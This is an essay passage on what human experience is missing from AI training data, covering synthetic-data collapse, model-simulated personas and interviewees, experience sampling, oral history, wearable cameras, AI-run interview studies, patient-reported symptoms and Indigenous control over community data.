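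A model can also leave groups out when it chooses a persona's traits itself. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to fit each one. The questionnaires did not cover race, politics or gender, so the models supplied these. GPT-4o made 99 per cent of its people white and about 0.1 per cent conservative. GPT-3.5 made 91 per cent of its people women, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-4o.

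The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and disregard for convention. The share of GPT-4o's personas who were LGBTQ+ rose from 30 to 94 per cent. A market researcher using this method to create a varied population would get a stereotype instead. GPT-4o had completed the questionnaires in an earlier simulation, so the study does not show how models would respond to real people's answers. The five models, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3, are now several generations old.

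### How rare cases disappear from synthetic training data

Errors in personas can accumulate if developers use generated text to train the next model. Li and colleagues call this process closed if each model is trained only on the previous model's output. By the data processing inequality, no model in such a sequence can contain more information about the world than its predecessor. In practice each usually contains less, because a finite sample omits some material, most likely the rare material.

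Suppose one in 1,000 accounts of a parent's last weeks mentions laughing together. If a model generates 1,000 accounts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning laughter, the chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. In that case, a new model trained only on those accounts would never mention it. If laughter survives the first round, it can still disappear later, because its share varies randomly from round to round until it reaches zero or 100 per cent. The share does not rise or fall on average, so it ends at zero in 99.9 per cent of such sequences. Generating more accounts per round delays the loss but does not prevent it.

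Software that favours more likely answers makes this happen much faster. In Aeon's example of favourite foods, squaring the probabilities cut biriyani from 10 per cent of answers to 2 per cent. If a second model learned from those answers and the software squared its probabilities too, biriyani would fall to 0.07 per cent.

Developers can avoid this by continuing to train on real data. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which the damage was worst when generated text gradually replaced real text, and smaller when every round included real text. Developers can also add information through an outside check. A program can verify a mathematical proof or test code, so a model can generate many attempts and learn from those that pass. This is why synthetic data has worked so well in mathematics and programming.

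The check has to stay independent of the model. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had a model infer a user's requirements and judge whether responses met them, then repeatedly trained it on its own judgments. The model became stricter each time and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the responses had not changed.

No program can check whether an invented account of nursing a parent is true to life. Former carers could reject the accounts that seem false, and their judgments would add information the model lacked. But each yes or no carries at most one bit, and carers could judge only what the model wrote. If the accounts no longer included laughter, for example, carers would have to notice it was missing and add it themselves.

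### Personas from published research

Existing research on people is another outside source. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to extract findings from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies in fields such as psychology, economics and political science. To simulate people's belief in false news, for example, their system retrieves relevant studies and identifies traits that predict it, such as a habit of analytical thinking. It then takes real combinations of age, education and other demographic facts from a survey or census, and assigns each persona the additional traits with probabilities that depend on those facts.

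They compared these personas with three alternatives: demographic facts alone, traits a model chose without consulting research, and generated life stories. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 played the personas. The new method did well on belief in false headlines and on attitudes to AI tools. The results were mixed on whether governments should reduce income differences, and some simpler personas did better.

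One weakness is that abstracts usually report whether one trait rises or falls with another, but not how strongly. GPT-5.2 supplied most of the missing strengths of these relationships, as well as the general shape of each trait's distribution. Human reviewers checked a sample against the full papers, but much of the detail in these personas still comes from the model's estimates. Reading the full papers could replace some of those estimates with measurements.

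The system also used only studies published since 2000 in leading journals and cited at least 20 times. It could give a simulated carer a realistic level of exhaustion if researchers had measured how exhaustion varies with age and income. A model would have to invent any trait that researchers had never thought to measure.

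## Interviews, diaries and recordings of experience that was never written down

People in interviews often bring up things that the interviewer had not thought to ask about. In *Simulacrum of Stories* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), 19 experienced qualitative researchers tested whether a language model could do the same. Each researcher brought a transcript from one of their recent studies, wrote a description of a similar participant, and questioned GPT-4-turbo as it played that person. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on this and asked nine questions on average.

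### What the interviewers noticed

Most of the researchers began as sceptics, and the first answers surprised them. One had studied older people and recognised a complaint from his own interviews, that care home residents have no say over their routines. Others admired the detail, but the model had been told to give detail and anecdotes, and its answers averaged more than 350 words. One researcher said, "You can have detail without depth," and complained that the amount of detail overwhelmed him.

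After several questions the answers still lacked particular people, places and events. The model mentioned an "unsafe neighbourhood" without saying who felt unsafe there or why. It also merged points of view. When it played a worker whose employer used software to manage staff, it listed benefits that managers believe in and workers seldom see. It rarely disagreed and tended to accept whatever a question assumed. By contrast, one researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers too little, until some drivers told her they had all the information they needed.

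Occupational therapists' answers also changed over time. In a first interview, they told one researcher that they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, they admitted that they often had to. The model gave only the sort of answer the therapists had given first.

Kapania and colleagues did not score the answers, and the researchers knew they were questioning a model, so the study cannot show how often they would mistake its answers for a person's. It tested only GPT-4-turbo, which is now several generations old. A newer model, or one working from a real person's interview, might give more concrete answers and disagree more often.

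Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the study, expects some of the gap to remain. She says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* that human participants contribute nuances that models cannot, "no matter how good the technology is". An experiment with one model cannot confirm that prediction.

Other objections in the study do not depend on how good the model is. People who described their working lives on a forum did not agree to have their posts used for simulated interviews, and a simulation might expose tactics that workers use against an employer. A researcher who writes the simulated participant's description also decides in advance what kind of person she will interview. And some people give interviews because they want someone to listen to them, which even a perfect simulation would not do. One researcher, speaking of trans people's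 health care, said she did not want to hear a computer agree that it was a problem.

### A beep at a random moment

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed *descriptive experience sampling* to record experience before people forget it or tidy it up. In the procedure described by Heavey, Hurlburt and Lefforge (2010), a participant carries a beeper that sounds at random about six times in a day, and at each beep she jots down what she was experiencing. Within 24 hours, an investigator interviews her about each moment. They repeat this over several days.

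The daughter in southern India chooses when to text her sister, whereas a randomly timed beeper would give every waking moment the same chance of being recorded. Five days would yield about 30 moments. If she was calm in 12 of them, or 40 per cent, the margin of error would be roughly 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or 18 percentage points. That is imprecise, but far narrower than the range of 2 to 97 per cent that her messages and calls allowed. She would have to report on every beep, though, including any that sounded while she was lifting her father.

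The method has revealed experiences that people rarely write about. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt found that 22 per cent of the sampled moments included a definite thought without words or images. For example, a person might wonder whether a friend will be late without saying so inwardly or picturing anything. A diary would give little sign of this, because writing a thought down puts it into words.

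Researchers cannot directly check a participant's report of her inner experience, but brain scans offer a partial test. In 2016 Hurlburt and three colleagues sampled the experiences of five people in a brain scanner. Activity in a part of the brain that processes sound fell when the participants spoke silently on instruction, but rose at moments for which they reported unprompted inner speech. The reports therefore corresponded to something real, at least in these five people, that an experimenter would miss by studying only inner speech produced on demand.

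The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is much less confident. For the book *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), he and Hurlburt jointly interviewed a young woman about her samples, and he doubted many of her answers despite the careful questioning. Someone asked how detailed a mental image was may supply details it never had. Practice may also change what participants notice, and the beep interrupts the experience it samples.

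### A death remembered in the wrong year

Oral historians record people talking about events decades after they happened. Alessandro Portelli's *The Death of Luigi Trastulli* (1991) is about a young steelworker whom police killed in the Italian town of Terni in March 1949, during a protest against Italy joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed said he died in 1953, during the street fighting that followed mass layoffs at the steelworks.

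Portelli could check the date of the killing against written records, so he knew the workers had it wrong. He treated the mistake as evidence of what the death meant to them. They had not been able to respond at the time, which humiliated them. Moving the death to 1953, when they did fight, gave it a cause and a response that matched its importance to them. No document from 1949 could record this meaning, because it took shape over the following years. A developer who filtered such transcripts for factual accuracy might throw out the most informative ones.

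What gets recorded also depends on who is there to talk and who is listening. Portelli's narrators were speaking to a sympathetic outsider about a defeat. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the USC Shoah Foundation's archive, one of the largest collections of recorded interviews, at 52,000 to 59,000 testimonies of genocide. Only survivors could give them, so more interviews would add other survivors' memories of the people who were killed, but not those people's own accounts.

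### Cameras that people wear

A wearable camera can record what people forget. In a 2015 study of diet, Luke Gemming and colleagues in New Zealand had 40 adults wear a camera that took pictures automatically through the day. Participants first listed what they remembered eating in the past 24 hours, then went through the pictures with a researcher and corrected the list. The pictures revealed 265 foods they had left out, many of them snacks.

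To check the reports independently, the researchers had participants drink water containing harmless rare isotopes. The rate at which these left the body showed how much energy each person was using, which is about how much a person of steady weight eats. From memory alone, men underestimated their intake by 17 per cent and women by 13 per cent. With the pictures, the errors fell to 9 and 7 per cent. Reporting bias explains much of the difference, since people may not think to mention a biscuit eaten standing up, but the camera recorded it.

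Part of the error remained. People may have taken the camera off, eaten out of its view, or eaten less because they were wearing it. A photograph also doesn't record whether somebody ate out of hunger or boredom.

Models can learn from recordings like these. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, on and off, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. They trained a small network, built for the study, to match video frames with transcripts of what adults were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, while guessing would get 25 per cent right. People seldom write down their everyday talk with a small child, so the transcripts could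 only be made from the recordings.

A camera in the daughter's house would record the lifting, the water and the steel cup. It would also record her father, who may be too ill to consent, and every neighbour who came to the door.

### Interviews with tens of thousands of people

Interviewers can ask people what their experiences meant to them, which a wearable camera can't record. Interviewers' time is expensive, so interview studies are usually small. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that a version of Claude conducted with 80,508 people in 70 languages during one week of December 2025. Everyone got the same main questions, and the model generated follow-up questions based on their answers.

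Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. One office worker in Colombia described cooking with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A woman whose mother had died said she talked to Claude about her guilt and longing because she had no friends or family to confide in. Almost no accounts like these appear in collections of public web pages.

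But the participants had selected themselves twice, by using Claude and then by accepting the invitation. About 5,000 of them, or 6 per cent, were in South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's population lives. The interview also asked about hopes before fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive. Claude sorted the answers and assigned each person a single main wish.

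In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) used a language model to interview 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning. Participants wrote 142 per cent more words than people do when typing answers into an empty text box. Pets came up as often as religion and spirituality, a result that a researcher writing a list of options might easily have missed. Sociologists judged the interviews comparable to those an average human expert could conduct by text chat. When the same tool interviewed 422 French voters before the 2024 election, some said they preferred it to a person because it would not judge them.

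Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human interviewer or OpenHermes 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The interviews covered times when the students had needed help with their studies, including a time when they had not asked for it. The model asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65 per cent more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. They found no clear difference between the two groups, but with so few students the study could have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point.

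Students skipped questions 22 times, all in interviews with the model. Perhaps it is easier to refuse a machine than a person sitting in the next room. If so, AI interviews may produce both more frank answers and more unanswered questions.

The interview guide also affects what an interviewer can find. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o interview 1,058 US adults about AI and their finances. Of 22 themes drawn from six published reports on the subject, 16 came up in the interviews. Mental health at work and the fairness of hiring software did not, which the researchers attribute to the guide: it never asked about them, and the model did not go beyond it. The interviews did add accounts of people rethinking their careers, which the reports lacked.

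Participants first read an instruction to share only what they would be comfortable posting in public. This protected them, but following it meant leaving out much of what public text already lacks.

GPT-4o and OpenHermes 2.5 are both old, and newer models may ask better questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists shallow follow-up questions and summaries that drop relevant details as risks, and both are worth checking for in any model. A developer who trained a model on the summaries and discarded the transcripts would lose some of the details the interviews were meant to collect.

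### What patients report and doctors do not record

Medicine is a good place to measure what people's own accounts add, because doctors keep records of the same events. *Without Small Data, AI in Health Care Contributes to Disparities*, an opinion article in Scientific American, describes a system for planning diabetes treatment that recorded only whether a patient had followed her treatment plan. It didn't record that some patients travelled for over an hour by bus or train to reach a clinic, or had jobs that kept them at work while it was open. A doctor who saw only that a patient hadn't followed her plan might conclude that she didn't care about her health.

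The article gives no measurements, but Massimo Di Maio and colleagues (2015) compared what 1,090 cancer patients in three drug trials reported about six side effects, such as nausea and loss of appetite, with what their doctors had written down. When a patient reported a side effect, the doctor had failed to record it 41 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the side effect. Even when patients gave a side effect the highest severity rating, doctors missed it 13 to 50 per cent of the time. A model trained on the doctors' notes would learn that these drugs are easier to tolerate than they are.

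Asking patients about their symptoms can change their treatment. Ethan Basch and colleagues (2017) followed 766 people with advanced cancer at one New York hospital. Some regularly reported their symptoms on a computer, and nurses received an alert when a symptom became severe. Median survival was 31.2 months in this group and 26.0 months among patients who received usual care. A later trial at 52 US cancer practices found no difference in survival, though patients who reported their symptoms had better physical function and symptom control. The evidence for improved comfort therefore looks stronger than the evidence for longer survival.

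The clearest result for AI concerns knee pain. Black patients in the United States report more pain from arthritic knees than white patients do, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally bad. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from problems in the knee that the grades miss. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. They trained an image-recognition network to predict the patient's own pain score, instead of the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent.

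So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grading system had overlooked, and the patients' reports allowed the network to find them. Networks trained on less diverse groups of patients explained less of the gap. The study found that an algorithm could reduce a bias already present in the grading, although Scientific American mentions the figure of 4.7 in a list of ways algorithms produce bias.

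In all three studies, patients answered fixed questions, often with a number. This made their experience easy to compare and to train on, but a pain score of 8 does not show whether the patient can still kneel to pray or carry a grandchild. Gautam and colleagues argue that developers should involve people with such experience starting at the design stage, when they can still influence which questions a system asks.

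### Knowledge that people decline to give

Some knowledge is missing from training data because the people who have it have chosen to withhold it. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud so that it could build a speech recogniser. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku then turned down companies that wanted the recordings. It shares them only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires projects to benefit Māori. Schools had once punished Māori children for speaking the language, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want outside companies to sell the language back to Māori.

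Someone auditing training data would find Māori scarce, as it was in Google's collection of 100 billion captioned images, and might recommend collecting more. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on data that included 1,381 hours of web audio the company had classified as Māori. This narrowed the gap as measured in hours, but Te Hiku objected that no one had asked the people whose voices and language these were.

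Te Hiku's licence is an example of *Indigenous data governance*, the principle that Indigenous peoples should decide collectively how others collect and use data about them. First Nations in Canada set out principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998. The CARE principles, which an international alliance of Indigenous groups published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under either set, one person's signature on a consent form may not be enough, because a story or a family history can belong to more people than the one telling it. Members of a community can also disagree about what to share, and neither set makes clear who should then decide.

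Researchers can also refuse to publish what they learn. The anthropologist Audra Simpson, who is Mohawk, interviewed people in her own community, Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, about who counts as a member and why. In *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007), she describes how interviewees sometimes stopped short of telling her what they both knew, and how she chose to leave out some of what she had learned. Outsiders had long used accounts of Mohawk life to judge the community's claims to land and self-government, and she did not want to give them more material.

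Neither the sampling account nor the limit account describes this kind of gap well. Language is not the obstacle, because the speakers can say what they know and do tell the people they choose. A larger or better-balanced sample could capture it only by overriding their decision. In Rubin's terms the answers are missing not at random, and a statistician would normally try to estimate them. But if people have withheld something deliberately, a good estimate may do the same harm as a leak. In the gap formula, *c* would stay above zero while the refusal lasted. It could fall if a developer offered terms that the community accepted, as Te Hiku's licence allows, and rise again if the developer broke them.

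Refusals also happen in ordinary interviews. A researcher in the study by Kapania and colleagues asked a gig worker about a practice among his coworkers, and could tell that he knew more than he was comfortable saying. A model playing such a worker might have answered at length. The daughter in southern India might tell her sister that she felt relieved when their father died and want nobody else to know, but a synthetic persona with her age, language and circumstances would answer the question for her.
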